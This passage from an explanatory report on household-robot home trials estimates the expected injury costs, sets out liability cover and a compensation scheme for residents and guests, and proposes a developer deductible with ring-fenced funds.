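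The developer can estimate the cost from the injury rates used earlier. Assume that a moderate injury costs $10,000 and a severe one $1 million. At one moderate injury per 10,000 robot-hours and one severe injury per million, the expected bill for 52,000 robot-hours is:

5.2 × $10,000 + 0.052 × $1,000,000 = $104,000,

or $2 per robot-hour. An insurer would charge more, because the true rates are unknown and household robots have almost no claims history. A high quotation is useful information in itself, since an insurer loses money if it believes a weak safety case.

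The insurance policy has to cover a bad trial as well as an average one. The trial ends after a second severe injury, so severe injuries should cost about $2 million in total, unless a faulty update hurts several people on the same day. Cover of $5 million, which California requires of companies testing self-driving cars, leaves room for that case. It may not be enough for a battery fire in an apartment block, where the neighbours' losses could exceed all the others, so trials in apartments need a higher limit for property damage.

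The compensation scheme should cover residents, guests and co-workers on equal terms. An independent doctor should decide whether the robot probably contributed to an injury, but the scheme should pay urgent medical bills before that decision. People who accept money should still be able to sue, though a court can deduct what they have already received. The developer should also pay fixed sums for privacy breaches, because someone whose bathroom photograph has leaked may have no medical bill to claim for.

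Automatic payment could make a developer less careful, since the insurer bears the cost. Having the developer pay the first $25,000 of each claim would preserve most of its incentive to prevent injuries, and at these prices would cover every moderate injury in full. The developer should set that money aside before the first robot arrives, in an account that its other creditors can't reach. The insurance and the account also have to last for several years after the final home visit, because a start-up may close long before an injured person recovers.
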